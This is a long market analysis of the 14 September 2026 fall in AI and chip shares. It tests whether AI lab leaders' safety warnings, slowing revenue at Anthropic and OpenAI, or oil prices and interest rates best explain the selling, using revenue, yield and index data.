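|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $4.8 billion | $11.6 billion | $16.8 billion | 34% | 13% |
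| OpenAI | $5.7 billion | $6.7 billion | $10 billion | 6% | 14% |
| Both | $10.5 billion | $18.3 billion | $26.8 billion | 20% | 14% |

Growth slowed sharply at Anthropic and more than doubled at OpenAI. OpenAI's second quarter probably looks a little weaker than it was, because the company had just stopped receiving its share of Microsoft's sales. Together, the two companies added $8.5 billion of quarterly revenue in the third quarter, up from $7.8 billion in the second, even though their combined percentage growth fell. A chipmaker might reasonably care more about the dollar amount, because its customers need money to pay for processors.

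Anthropic's reported revenue was $4.7 billion or $4.8 billion in the first quarter and $11.5 billion or $11.6 billion in the second, depending on the report. These differences are too small to change the trend.

### Blodget's argument that Anthropic barely grew after July

Henry Blodget, a former Wall Street internet analyst, thought the quarterly figures hid a much sharper slowdown. In *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)* (Blodget, 2026), published the day after Anthropic's disclosure, he combined them with the run rate from the summer:

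1. A run rate of $65 billion in July means revenue of about $5.4 billion that month.
2. The whole quarter brought in $16.8 billion, which leaves $11.4 billion for August and September, or $5.7 billion each.
3. Revenue therefore hardly rose after July.

If growth was steady, revenue rose about 3.3% a month, from $5.4 billion in July to $5.6 billion in August and $5.8 billion in September. The quarter's total could still be 45% higher than the second quarter's because July was already 40% above the second quarter's monthly average.

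Blodget also noticed that Anthropic did not give investors a run rate for September, and inferred that the number would not have looked impressive. The inference is reasonable, since the company had readily announced its run rate when it was rising fast, but the lack of a figure is only weak evidence.

The argument depends mostly on what "$65 billion in July" means. Blodget assumed that it was July's revenue multiplied by twelve. But the reports said that Anthropic had reached this level by the end of July, and a run rate can be calculated from less than a month of revenue, as The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue run rate tops $65bn, a source says* pointed out. If $65 billion was the pace on the last day of July, the month brought in less than $5.4 billion and more of the quarter's revenue came later. Steady growth of about 6.5% a month then fits the quarter's total, and the run rate reaches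 about $74 billion by the end of September. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, arrived at the same figure, according to *AI交易，增速开始不及预期* (2026) on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网).

Blodget also has to assume that the run rate and the quarterly revenue count the same things, which nobody outside Anthropic could check. The reports put the July run rate at "more than" $65 billion, and a higher July figure would strengthen his case because it would leave less of the quarter's revenue for August and September. Anthropic was therefore probably growing at between 3% and 7% a month in those two months. That is a severe slowdown from 34% a month in the spring, though few other companies of its size grow even that fast.

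The reason for the slowdown is less clear. Blodget suggested that August is a quiet month, that Anthropic may have lacked the computing power to meet demand, or that customers were moving to cheaper models. 虎嗅网 reported that two large customers, Meta and Microsoft, had begun to use more of their own tools, and that OpenAI's new models had become serious competition.

Anthropic also turned some business away. It told investors that 5% to 7% of its revenue had come from distillation, in which other developers train their models on Claude's answers, and that it had sharply restricted this during the third quarter. If distillation brought in 6% of July's revenue and stopped completely at the start of August, the rest of the business then grew by nearly 8% a month, even using Blodget's figure for July. In that case, the restriction could account for about 40% of the drop from the 14% a month of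 early summer. A partial or later restriction would account for less.

### Forecasts, chip sales and OpenAI's stall

An investor at the October meeting told Reuters that Anthropic still expected a run rate of $110 billion by the end of the year. Reaching that would take growth of 14% a month from September's $74 billion, or nearly 17% a month from Blodget's figure of $69 billion. Growth would have had to at least double from its late-summer rate. Anthropic had a reason to be optimistic because it was about to sell shares, but it had also beaten its forecasts earlier in the year.

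Investors seem to have believed it only in part. *Investors Disturbed by Anthropic's Financial Data* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that some of them lowered their valuation from $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion after the disclosure. The IPO went ahead in November at roughly the lower valuation, which was still far above May's. Buyers knew about the slower growth by then, and many still wanted the shares.

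They had also seen that Anthropic was making money, at least by its own measure. Its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out the cost of paying staff in shares, was 11% in the third quarter. Its cash flow was positive, and it earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on computing. But most of the hundreds of billions of dollars of computing that Anthropic had agreed to buy still lay ahead, so it needed to keep growing even if it was already profitable.

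Nvidia's sales did not slow. In November it reported that its quarterly revenue, most of which comes from data centres, had doubled in a year. But customers order processors months ahead, so these sales mostly reflect what hyperscalers and laboratories had planned before September. They are therefore poor evidence of what businesses were paying for AI, though they make it likely that nobody had cut orders by the autumn.

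OpenAI's growth stopped soon afterwards. In October it had told investors to expect a run rate of at least $70 billion by the end of the year, which required growth of about 12% a month. At the end of November the run rate was still about $50 billion, some 20% below what the company had hoped for by then, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Insiders mainly blamed the disappointing debut of its new model, GPT-6.2. Both consumers and businesses spent less than OpenAI expected in October and November, according to *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles* (Faisal, 2026). Landymore put OpenAI's operating loss for the previous quarter at $13.5 billion.

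This looks like the slowing growth Burry had described, but it came after his post. Altman could not have been covering up a stall that had not happened yet, though he may have feared one.

### Whether growth was slowing, and who could have known

Anthropic's growth was slowing when Amodei published his essay. The company could see its sales for August and early September, and the later figures strongly suggest that they were growing much more slowly than in the spring. OpenAI was growing faster than in the first half of the year. Its run rate rose by 35% in roughly the first half of the third quarter and by about 25% in the second half, a slight slowdown but still about 16% a month.

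Burry's theory therefore fits neither company well. OpenAI had put off its IPO but had little slowdown to hide. Anthropic did have a slowdown, but it went ahead with its IPO and gave investors the figures a month after the warnings.

On 14 September, ordinary investors could have suspected a slowdown, but they could not have known how sharp it was. The table shows when each figure became public.

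| Date in 2026 | What became public | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | OpenAI's run rate is about to pass $40 billion | Semafor |
| 15 August | Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was over $11.5 billion | Lipschultz and Metz |
| 17 August | Anthropic's run rate passed $65 billion by the end of July | Axios |
| 9 September | The heaviest business users cut AI spending per employee in August | Roytburg |
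| **14 September** | **AI shares fall** | |
| 29 September | OpenAI's run rate is nearing $70 billion (later corrected) | Mills |
| 8 October | OpenAI's run rate was nearly $50 billion at the end of September | Mills |
| 14 October | Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion | Blodget |
| 3 December | OpenAI's run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November | Landymore |

No revenue figures for August or September were public when shares fell. The only direct evidence about August was Ramp's data, which covered customers' spending rather than the laboratories' sales. The delay to OpenAI's IPO was the weekend's most obvious hint of weak sales, but Gizmodo had already described the delay as widely expected.

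Professional investors may have been better informed. According to 虎嗅网, SemiAnalysis analyst Joey Brookhart said in October that investors had been lowering their estimates of Anthropic's run rate for three months. If so, some started in July, two months before the warnings. They could have sold on 14 September because they doubted Anthropic's growth, but they had doubted it for weeks and learned nothing new about its revenue that weekend.

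## Oil, interest rates and the Federal Reserve

Over the weekend of 12 September, investors also learned that Saudi Arabia had shut its East-West pipeline after drone attacks by the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen. Saudi Arabia had been using the pipeline to send oil to the Red Sea because Iranian attacks on tankers had largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, the usual way out of the Persian Gulf. On Monday morning the price of Brent crude, the international benchmark, came close to $110 a barrel. In early July it had been below $72, Choe reported.

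Expensive oil pushes up other prices, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raises interest rates to bring inflation down. Investors who expect higher inflation and higher rates demand a higher return, or yield, on government bonds. The yield on ten-year US bonds was 3.97% before the war with Iran began in February and 4.96% on Friday 11 September. On Monday it reached 5.01%, its highest since October 2023, according to AFP's *Yield on 10-year US Treasury note at 5% for 1st time* (2026). Traders put the chance of a Federal Reserve rate rise that Wednesday at 88%, Xinhua reported.

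Most accounts of the fall in AI shares treated oil and interest rates as minor causes. Venema (2026), in *Stocks Slip on AI Safety Worries, Rising Oil Prices*, wrote that they "didn't help". Roytburg went a little further, writing, "Everything investors dislike is happening at once." If rates caused most of the selling, both the safety and growth explanations are wrong.

### How interest rates affect AI shares

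Higher rates can hurt AI companies by making future profits worth less today and by making borrowing more expensive. 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Hits 5.15%, Tightening the Squeeze on Borrowers* (2026) describes both effects.

Suppose investors discount profits at 8% a year. A payment of $100 due next year is then worth $92.59 today, and one due in twenty years is worth $21.45. If the discount rate rises to 9%, the first payment loses about 1% of its value and the second about 17%. People who buy AI shares are paying largely for profits they expect many years from now, so higher rates should lower the prices of those shares more than the share price of a company whose profits have stopped growing. The effect is weaker when yields rise because of inflation, since companies can usually raise prices as well.

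The cost of borrowing matters most to neoclouds. For example, a hypothetical neocloud that borrows $10 billion at 9% to build a data centre earning $1.1 billion a year before interest would pay $900 million in interest and keep $200 million. At 10%, it would pay $1 billion and keep $100 million, half as much. If Microsoft paid for the same building with its own cash, it would owe no interest, though it would give up what the cash could have earned elsewhere.

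Higher interest rates raise costs for a neocloud with fixed-rate loans only when it refinances them or borrows to build again. Chipmakers lose sales later, if neoclouds decide that new data centres would no longer be profitable and order fewer processors.

AFP reported that analysts partly blamed the AI boom for high yields, because it had added so many new bonds to the market. A slowdown in AI spending would mean less borrowing, so investors who expected one had some reason to expect yields to fall.

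### The order of events on 14 September

Asian markets reopened to both the pipeline news and the AI warnings, so we can't tell from the timing of the first falls which one mattered, but the pattern across the region is more helpful. Chan (2026), in *Asian shares are mixed and OpenAI investor SoftBank shares plunge*, reported that Brent was up 3.2% at $107.94 while SoftBank was down 11.2%. But the main share indices in Hong Kong, Shanghai and Australia were slightly higher, and Japan's Nikkei 225, which includes SoftBank, was down only 0.8%. China and Japan both import most of their oil, so an oil shock large enough to cut SoftBank's value by a tenth should have hurt many more companies.

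Dan Baker, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, told Chan that SoftBank's fall probably reflected the possibility that regulators would slow AI development.

The table follows the rest of the day in New York time.

| Time | Oil and bond yields | Shares | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday's close | Ten-year yield 4.96% | S&P 500 up 0.9% | Choe; Chan |
| Monday, 9:37 a.m. | – | Chip index down nearly 6% | 第一财经 |
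| About 10:07 a.m. | – | Chip index down about 5% | 21世纪经济报道 |
| About 10:30 a.m. | Ten-year yield 5.01% | – | AFP |
| Monday's close | Ten-year yield 4.98%, Brent $105.68 | Chip index down 5.86%, Nasdaq Composite down 0.6% | Choe; 21世纪经济报道 |

The chip index had lost almost 6% nearly an hour before AFP recorded the yield at 5.01%. Yields may have started rising overnight, but 5.01% was only 0.05 percentage points above Friday's level.

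Oil prices eased later in the day after Trump announced that Russia and Ukraine would stop attacking each other's energy plants, according to APA. Russia had not confirmed this. Bond yields also fell back, and the Nasdaq Composite recovered more than half of its early loss. Cheaper oil may also have helped the few large chipmakers that regained some ground, but the chip index did not recover. If oil and yields had been the main reason for the index's fall, it should have risen when they eased.

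The fall in yields is also evidence against an extinction scare, which should have pushed yields up and kept them there. Yields fell with the price of oil, even though Amodei and Altman had not withdrawn their warnings.

### Which shares higher rates should have hurt

A higher discount rate lowers the value of future profits at every company, so it can't explain why Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet rose while chipmakers fell. The sharp rises in several software and cybersecurity stocks are even harder to reconcile with a higher discount rate, because investors also value many of those companies for profits far in the future.

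High borrowing costs explain the pattern somewhat better, since they hurt heavily indebted companies more than companies with plenty of cash. But they give investors no obvious reason to pay more for Microsoft, unless investors expect its indebted competitors to drop out. Nvidia doesn't depend on loans to make its chips, so high borrowing costs would hurt it only if its customers cut their orders.

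Oracle and the neoclouds are the most likely to have suffered from higher rates. We don't have share prices for the neoclouds, so we can't compare their losses with Nvidia's. If Oracle borrowed all of the $40 billion it planned to raise in one year, an extra percentage point of interest would cost it $400 million a year. An extra 0.02 points, the rise in the ten-year yield between Friday's and Monday's closes, would cost it $8 million a year.

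Lenders also charge risky borrowers more than they charge the US government. If the warnings made lenders doubt that AI laboratories would keep renting data centres, neoclouds would pay more for loans even if government bond yields stayed the same. An extra half a percentage point would cost the neocloud in the example $50 million a year on new debt, compared with $2 million from that day's rise in yields. The warnings could therefore have hurt neoclouds that Monday by raising their borrowing costs.

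Timothy Arcuri, an analyst at the bank UBS, told APA that chipmakers faced a "new" and considerable risk. He doubted that data-centre construction would slow drastically, because the leading AI laboratories had recently committed to large investments. But he thought chipmakers could meet expectations only if construction went very well. High yields were hardly a new risk, since they had been rising for months.

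### The Federal Reserve's decision

AI shares were steadier on Tuesday morning, according to the Associated Press' *AI stocks hold steadier as Wall Street drifts lower* (2026). The wider market had slipped by the close, and this time the agency blamed oil prices and bond yields in *US stocks slip after oil prices and the bond market crank up* (2026).

On Wednesday 16 September the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate to a range of 3.75% to 4%, its first increase in three years. The vote was 12–0 (Rogers, 2026, *Fed under Warsh hands down unanimous September rate decision*). US shares at first kept their small gains for the day, as one would expect after a decision that traders had considered very likely. They fell after the Fed chairman, Kevin Warsh, said repeatedly that inflation was too high and that the economy seemed to be strengthening. Fed officials' median forecast for the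 year-end rate had also risen, from 3.8% in June to 4.1%.

The Dow Jones Industrial Average lost 1.2% that day and the S&P 500 lost 0.4%, according to the Associated Press' *U.S. stocks slip after the Fed hikes interest rates* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite, which gives technology companies much more weight, fell by less than 0.1%. On Monday the Nasdaq had fallen more than the Dow, by 0.6% compared with 0.3%. Technology shares therefore fell fairly little on the day with the clearest news about interest rates.

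Chip shares rebounded on Thursday, but relief about interest rates is not a very convincing explanation. The Federal Reserve's meeting had given investors reason to expect more rate rises than officials had forecast in June. This weakens the argument that investors sold chip shares on Monday because they were nervous about the meeting, then bought them back once it was over.

Yields kept rising after that. The ten-year yield first closed above 5% on 21 September, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Breaks 5% for the First Time This Cycle* (2026). Around 23 September it jumped 0.15 percentage points in one day to 5.11%, the same site reported in *10-Year Treasury yield hits 5.11%, what it means for your portfolio* (2026). According to Choe's *Wall Street closes in on a winning September* (2026), the yield reached its highest level since 2002 on 29 September, yet on 30 September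 the S&P 500 was close to a small gain for the month.

Chip shares did not follow yields either. If rising yields had caused the fall, chip shares should have kept falling through late September, but by 9 October they had more than made up their loss.

### How much of the fall interest rates can explain

The formula P = D/(r−g), where P is the share price, D the next annual dividend, r the discount rate and g the dividend growth rate, gives a rough estimate of how higher yields affect share prices. If the discount rate rises by 0.02 percentage points, as the ten-year yield did between Friday's and Monday's closes, a share with an r−g of 3% loses about 0.7% of its value. A faster-growing company with an r−g of 2% loses about 1%. The discount rate would have had to rise by 0.12 to 0.19 points, roughly six to nine times as much, to account for the whole 5.86% fall in the chip index.

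The Nasdaq's recovery on Monday gives a second estimate. The index regained 0.7 percentage points while the ten-year yield reversed three fifths of its rise and Brent about four fifths. If falling oil prices and yields caused the entire recovery, the part of their rise that remained at the close would explain a loss of 0.2% to 0.5%, a large part of the Nasdaq's 0.6% fall. Other things, such as gains in software shares, probably helped the recovery too, so the true figure may be lower. Even if chip shares react twice as strongly as the Nasdaq to oil and yields, the estimated loss for the chip index is at most about 1%.

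Both methods therefore leave about five percentage points of the chip index's fall unexplained. Oil and interest rates explain the wider market's morning losses and later recovery much better than they explain the fall in chip shares. They may also explain part of the 1.44% fall in the S&P 500's industrial companies, some of which burn a lot of fuel, though others sell equipment to data centres.

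Higher rates can hit AI shares much harder than they did in September. South Korea's Kospi index fell more than 8% on 8 June as investors dumped technology shares and strong US jobs data led traders to expect a rate rise, according to CNA's *Rout in Seoul stocks leads Asian losses* (2026). In September, traders already expected the rate rise before the weekend, and yields barely changed on the day.

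The rise in yields of a full percentage point since February could still have made the fall worse. With government bonds paying almost 5%, investors had a better alternative to expensive chip shares than they'd had in the winter, and some may have needed only a small reason to sell. But chip shares had risen strongly in 2026 despite rising yields, so high yields alone don't explain why investors sold on that Monday.

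## How AI shares fell at other times in 2026

On at least three other days between June and October 2026, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index fell further than it did on 14 September. Reporters blamed those falls on high share prices or on doubts that companies would ever earn back their spending on AI, and did not link any of them to a safety warning. In October shares also fell on news about AI revenue, so that month is the best guide to how investors react to news that growth is weaker than they thought.

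### June, July and August

South Korean technology shares plunged on 8 June, and two days later the S&P 500 lost 1.6% in another sell-off of AI companies, according to the Associated Press's *Sell-off for AI stocks knocks Wall Street back* (2026).

A larger fall began on Monday 22 June, when Alphabet lost 5% and SpaceX 16%. Samsung and SK Hynix then fell 12% each in Seoul, and Micron lost more than 13% in New York on Tuesday, according to NPR's *Is AI 'one big bubble?'* (2026). On 22 October the chip index lost 6.7%, which Reuters found was its steepest fall since that Tuesday, according to EconoTimes' *Semiconductor Index Drops 6.7% as Nasdaq Slides on AI Spending Doubts* (2026). The index must therefore have lost at least 6.7% on the Tuesday in June.

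NPR attributed the selling to doubts about the return on more than $1 trillion of AI investment and to nervousness before Micron's results. Luria, the analyst who expected hyperscalers to benefit from a slowdown, said the market kept swinging between believing that every AI company would win and believing that AI was one big bubble. *AI boom may be on its last legs amid stock volatility* (Ma, 2026) attributed the plunge in Seoul more specifically to SK Hynix saying it planned to slow down its AI memory business. Investors were evidently ready to sell chip shares on any hint of slower growth in orders, whoever it came from.

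Micron's results on Wednesday were strong, but shares soon fell again. Ma blamed price rises at Apple, which was short of chips, and a report that OpenAI might delay its IPO to 2027. Altman said much the same about the IPO in September. If the possible delay led investors to sell AI shares in June, when nobody was talking about a slowdown, it may have led some to sell on 14 September too. But the June report also made Altman's remark less surprising.

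The chip index fell 6.3% on 1 July and 5.5% on 2 July, according to the Miami Herald's *Michael Burry warns AI stocks may be nearing a painful turn*. The article also reported Burry's argument that investors had priced chipmakers as if the spending boom could never disappoint. Chip share prices were near their highest in fifteen years relative to expected profits.

The July falls looked a lot like the September one. The Nasdaq Composite lost less than 1% on each of the two days, and since chipmakers make up a large part of it, many of its other members must have held steady or risen. Chip shares can therefore fall 6% while most of the technology sector holds up, even when nobody is calling for slower AI development, so the gap between chipmakers and the wider market on 14 September is weaker evidence for the safety explanation than it first appears. The jump in cybersecurity shares is better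 evidence, because the fund that tracks them had its best day ever.

Less is known about August. Wheatley (2026) reported in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* that the Nasdaq's 1.25% loss on 8 October was its worst since the middle of August, but gave no cause for the August fall. The Nasdaq must have lost at least 1.25% on one day in August, about twice its loss on 14 September. The chip index had no day in August as bad as 14 September.

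| Date in 2026 | Chip index | Nasdaq Composite | Cause reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June | down at least 6.7% | down over 2% | Doubts about returns on AI spending; SK Hynix's plans |
| 1 July | down 6.3% | down 0.66% | High share prices |
| 2 July | down 5.5% | down 0.80% | High share prices |
| Mid-August | down less than 5.86% | down at least 1.25% | – |
| **14 September** | **down 5.86%** | **down 0.6%** | **Warnings and calls for a slowdown** |
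| 8 October | down over 3% | down 1.25% | OpenAI's revenue |
| 14 October | – | down 1.88% | Inflation; borrowing costs; Anthropic's slower growth |
| 22 October | down 6.7% | down 2.6% | Doubts about returns on AI spending |

A fall of this size is unlikely to have come on 14 September by pure coincidence. The chip index fell by 5.86% or more on at least three of the about 90 other trading days between 23 June and 30 October. It may also have done so on 30 October, when it was down more than 7% before noon, according to EconoTimes' *Intel Leads Semiconductor Selloff as Philadelphia Index Falls More Than 7%* (2026). The chance of such a fall on any given day was therefore around 4%, and Amodei chose when to publish without knowing what shares would do on Monday. The calculation is rough, because bad days tend to come in clusters, and it can't separate the effect of the warnings from that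 of the other news that weekend.

### October, when the news was about growth

Chip shares had more than recovered by Tuesday 6 October. The PHLX Semiconductor Index closed that day at 13,217.82, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026). That was about 12% above its level before Amodei's essay and 19% above its close on 14 September. The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq closed at record highs the same day, and Nvidia's market value was approaching $6 trillion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026).

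But the recovery was uneven, and a few very large chip companies accounted for much of it. A week later, 22 of the index's 30 members were more than 20% below their highest prices, nearly all set in May or June, according to 金融界's *AI热潮突然降温！芯片股遭遇16个月最惨连跌，华尔街开始动摇* (2026).

The index fell on 7 October and on each of the next seven trading days. On the second of those days, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion, about $20 billion below the figure investors had read the week before. Shares had opened lower, and Wheatley noted that they fell faster after the report came out. The Nasdaq-100, an index of the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, fell as much as 2% before recovering slightly, according to APA's *US-Börsen schließen überwiegend tiefer, Nasdaq unter Druck* (2026).

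Some of the shares that fell most belonged to companies that depended on OpenAI. Oracle, which had contracts with OpenAI worth billions of dollars, lost 5.5%, and CoreWeave lost 8%. 郑 (2026), in *OpenAI被曝年化收入不及预期，多只美股半导体股集体下挫*, reported falls of 2.9% at Nvidia, 3.9% at AMD and 4.35% at Broadcom, and described each company's ties to OpenAI. Broadcom was designing a custom chip with OpenAI and was reportedly discussing $50 billion of debt to help pay for it. Nvidia owned shares in OpenAI, and AMD had given OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each. But Intel, which had no such tie in 郑's account, lost 5.3%, more than any of the three.

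Interest rates can't explain that day's losses, because the ten-year yield fell by 0.05 percentage points to 5.227%, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Sinks 345 Points as OpenAI Revenue Woes Weigh on Tech Stocks*. 凤凰网's *AI股集体下跌，纳指跌1.25%；油价和收益率施压* (2026) reported that Brent crude oil rose 4% to $104.28. Yet the Dow also rose slightly. Of October's falls, this one shows most clearly how investors reacted to disappointing revenue.

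Bengio's appeal to safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies also appeared on 8 October, but neither APA nor Kiplinger mentioned it in explaining the fall. Without the revenue report, a reporter looking for a cause might well have picked the appeal. That is a reason for some caution about the explanations in September's newspapers.

### Inflation, debt and the rest of the slide

On Wednesday 14 October, investors learned that consumer prices had risen 3.7% in a year, more than expected, and that Anthropic had grown much more slowly in the third quarter than in the spring. CoreWeave shares fell 15.5%, Nebius 10.1% and Oracle 8.8%, according to *Anthropic营收增速下滑，AI股遭抛售，市场重新审视增长与资本开支* (吕, 2026). *Wall Street stocks fall as inflation hits 3.7%* (Choe, 2026) reported that the US market was having its worst day since July in morning trading.

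Reporters disagreed about which news mattered more. Mikolajczak, Kumar R and Chauhan (2026) blamed inflation and borrowing costs in *Red hot CPI report fuels AI rout*, while 吕 also pointed to Anthropic. Kim Forrest, chief investment officer at Bokeh Capital Partners, told Reuters that investors were learning that some large AI companies might earn less than expected, according to 凤凰网.

Jeffrey Favuzza of the investment bank Jefferies wrote on 13 October that most investors hoped Anthropic would announce a target of more than $80 billion in annual recurring revenue, 金融界 reported. He thought uncertainty about the announcement might be the main reason for the slide up to that point. He also mentioned a remark by Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, that raising money might be the biggest obstacle to building AI infrastructure.

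Tan's remark fits what happened to CoreWeave. The company sold a bond in June at a yield of 9.625%, and by mid-October investors were demanding about 15%, according to 凤凰网. At that rate, the hypothetical neocloud in the previous section would pay $1.5 billion a year in interest on a data centre that earns $1.1 billion. Government bond yields had risen far less since June, so most of the increase came from doubts about CoreWeave itself. Its chief executive, Mike Intrator, told staff in a memo that the market was being irrational.

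These doubts could have come from weak growth at the AI laboratories, since CoreWeave needs its tenants' rent to repay its debts. They could also have come from CoreWeave's own borrowing. The Straits Times' *Nasdaq climbs as US chip and AI-linked stocks bounce back* (2026) reported that CoreWeave's shares lost more than 25% in the week to 16 October over worries about $50 billion of debt.

The chip index lost 15.7% over eight sessions, its longest losing run since October 2008. General interest rates explain little of the fall. The ten-year yield went down, from at least 5.28% on 6 October, the day before the slide began, to 5.15% on 19 October, the first trading day after it ended. There was also some news specific to chips. For example, progress at the Chinese memory maker CXMT raised fears of more competition, according to 虎嗅网.

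The index rebounded 1.6% on 19 October. Michael James, a trader at Rosenblatt Securities, told Reuters that nothing had changed since Friday except that "nothing bad happened over the weekend". On 22 October the index dropped 6.7% to 10,732, 3.6% below its close on 14 September.

Chip shares plunged even though Meta, a large customer, had raised the bottom of its forecast for 2026 capital expenditure from $130 billion to $135 billion in the results it had just reported. Angelo Kourkafas, a strategist at Edward Jones, wrote that investors were weighing the cost of AI infrastructure against uncertainty about when it would pay off, EconoTimes reported. The ten-year yield fell from 5.13% to 4.96% that day, so higher rates didn't cause the drop.

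AI shares fell again in November. The Associated Press's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) described a "wipeout" on 5 November in shares tied to data-centre construction. Another sell-off deepened on 25 November as new figures showed that inflation was still high, according to the Associated Press's *AI rout drags Wall Street lower as S&P 500 slumps* (2026).

### How the hyperscalers moved

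Hyperscalers should hold steady or rise if investors expect a slowdown, but those that depend on rent from the AI laboratories should fall if investors doubt AI revenue. On 8 October Alphabet fell 0.6%, after trading higher earlier in the day, while Oracle fell 5.5%. Both rent out computing power, but Oracle relied more on OpenAI and on borrowed money. Oracle had also done worse than Alphabet during the session on 14 September, by about eight percentage points, compared with about five on 8 October.

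The other large hyperscalers, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, almost certainly held up much better than chipmakers over the whole slide, as they had in September. The four companies made up 17% of the S&P 500 in April, according to Reuters figures in the Miami Herald. The chip index fell 14.4% between 6 and 19 October. If the four had fallen as much, they alone would have taken about 2.4% off the S&P 500, but it lost only 1.6%, and part of that came from chipmakers' losses.

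So hyperscalers can do better than chipmakers even when the bad news is about revenue. A company with large profits from advertising or software is safer than one that sells chips to customers who may run out of money. But 14 September was different because Microsoft and Meta *rose*. Alphabet's small loss on 8 October fits the idea that investors expect hyperscalers to gain from a slowdown but not from weak revenue, though it is only one company on one day. In June, when investors doubted that AI spending would pay off, Alphabet fell 5% in a day.

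### September and October compared

| | September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Calls for a slowdown, with OpenAI's IPO delay and dearer oil | OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, with high inflation and worries about debt |
| Fall in the chip index | 5.86% | 15.7% |
| Fall in the Nasdaq Composite | 0.6% | 1.25% on 8 October, 1.88% on 14 October |
| Length | One day, nearly all of it by 9:37 a.m. | Eight trading days |
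| Fell most | Optical suppliers, Arm, SoftBank | CoreWeave, Nebius, Dell, Oracle |
| Large hyperscalers | Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet up; Amazon down | Alphabet down 0.6% on 8 October |
| Other shares that rose | Cybersecurity and software companies | Oil companies and Palantir on 8 October |
| Ten-year yield | Up 0.02 points on the day | Lower after the slide than before it |
| Recovery | 12% above its pre-essay level by 6 October | Brief rebound, then a lower close on 22 October |

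The two falls differed most in how long they lasted. Sixteen trading days after 14 September, chip shares were well above where they had started, although no AI lab leader had withdrawn a warning. In October, each piece of news about revenue or debt led to more selling, and the rebound failed within the week. The September recovery fits the safety explanation better, since investors who sold over a possible slowdown could buy back once orders seemed safe.

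But revenue news may have helped the September recovery too. On 29 September Axios reported that OpenAI's run rate was nearing $70 billion, which would have given investors who sold in mid-September over doubts about growth a good reason to buy again. According to 郑, Nvidia's shares rose on each of the next five trading days, until 6 October. On 8 October the Financial Times corrected the figure, and chip shares lost part of those gains. Chip shares had begun to recover by 17 September, though, so the $70 billion figure can explain only the later part of the rise.

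On 8 October, the chip index fell a little over 3% in response to a report that the best-known AI laboratory had $20 billion less annualized revenue than investors believed. The September fall was nearly twice as large, although no revenue figures came out that weekend. If doubts about growth caused all of the September fall, investors must have reacted more strongly to a hint of weak sales than to an actual figure. That seems unlikely but is possible, because much of the $20 billion gap may have come from accounting, and informed investors may not have taken the news very seriously.

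Investors sold AI shares in October when growth disappointed, but they could have sold for a different reason in September. Conditions also differed between the two months. Lenders were visibly worried about neoclouds by October, and the inflation figures came out on the same day as Anthropic's. Only 8 October comes close to showing the effect of revenue news alone, but chip shares had already started to fall the day before.

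### Whether shares reacted to later safety news

If investors sold in September because they feared a slowdown, they should have sold again whenever one became more likely. The first test came on 29 September, when AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments described in *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. Nvidia's run of gains began the next day. The accord was voluntary and didn't threaten chip orders, so investors had little reason to sell. Some may have been relieved that the government had not gone further.

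It is unclear whether the accord caused the rise, because Axios published the $70 billion figure on the same day. On 28 September, Nvidia had also added $150 billion to its share buyback programme.

OpenAI's actions are a harder test of the safety explanation. 郑 wrote that the company paused training, evaluation and inference involving tool use in its frontier models, and reportedly gave up on GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. TechSpot had already reported a pause in training by 1 October. One of the two laboratories that mattered most had actually slowed down, yet chip shares kept rising for several days after the slowdown became public.

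Investors may have stopped believing that a slowdown would reduce chip orders, or they may only ever have feared a coordinated slowdown, not a pause at OpenAI alone. Both explanations are compatible with investors having feared a slowdown on 14 September, but the first implies that they soon decided they had overreacted.

By early December, members of Congress had proposed three major measures that would let the government block dangerous AI models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which is close to the slowdown Amodei had asked for. Anthropic would be among the companies most affected, but Fortune reported that its shares were about 45% above their offer price on 4 December, after dipping below it within a week of the IPO. None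 of the proposals had become law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so investors could reasonably wait before selling.
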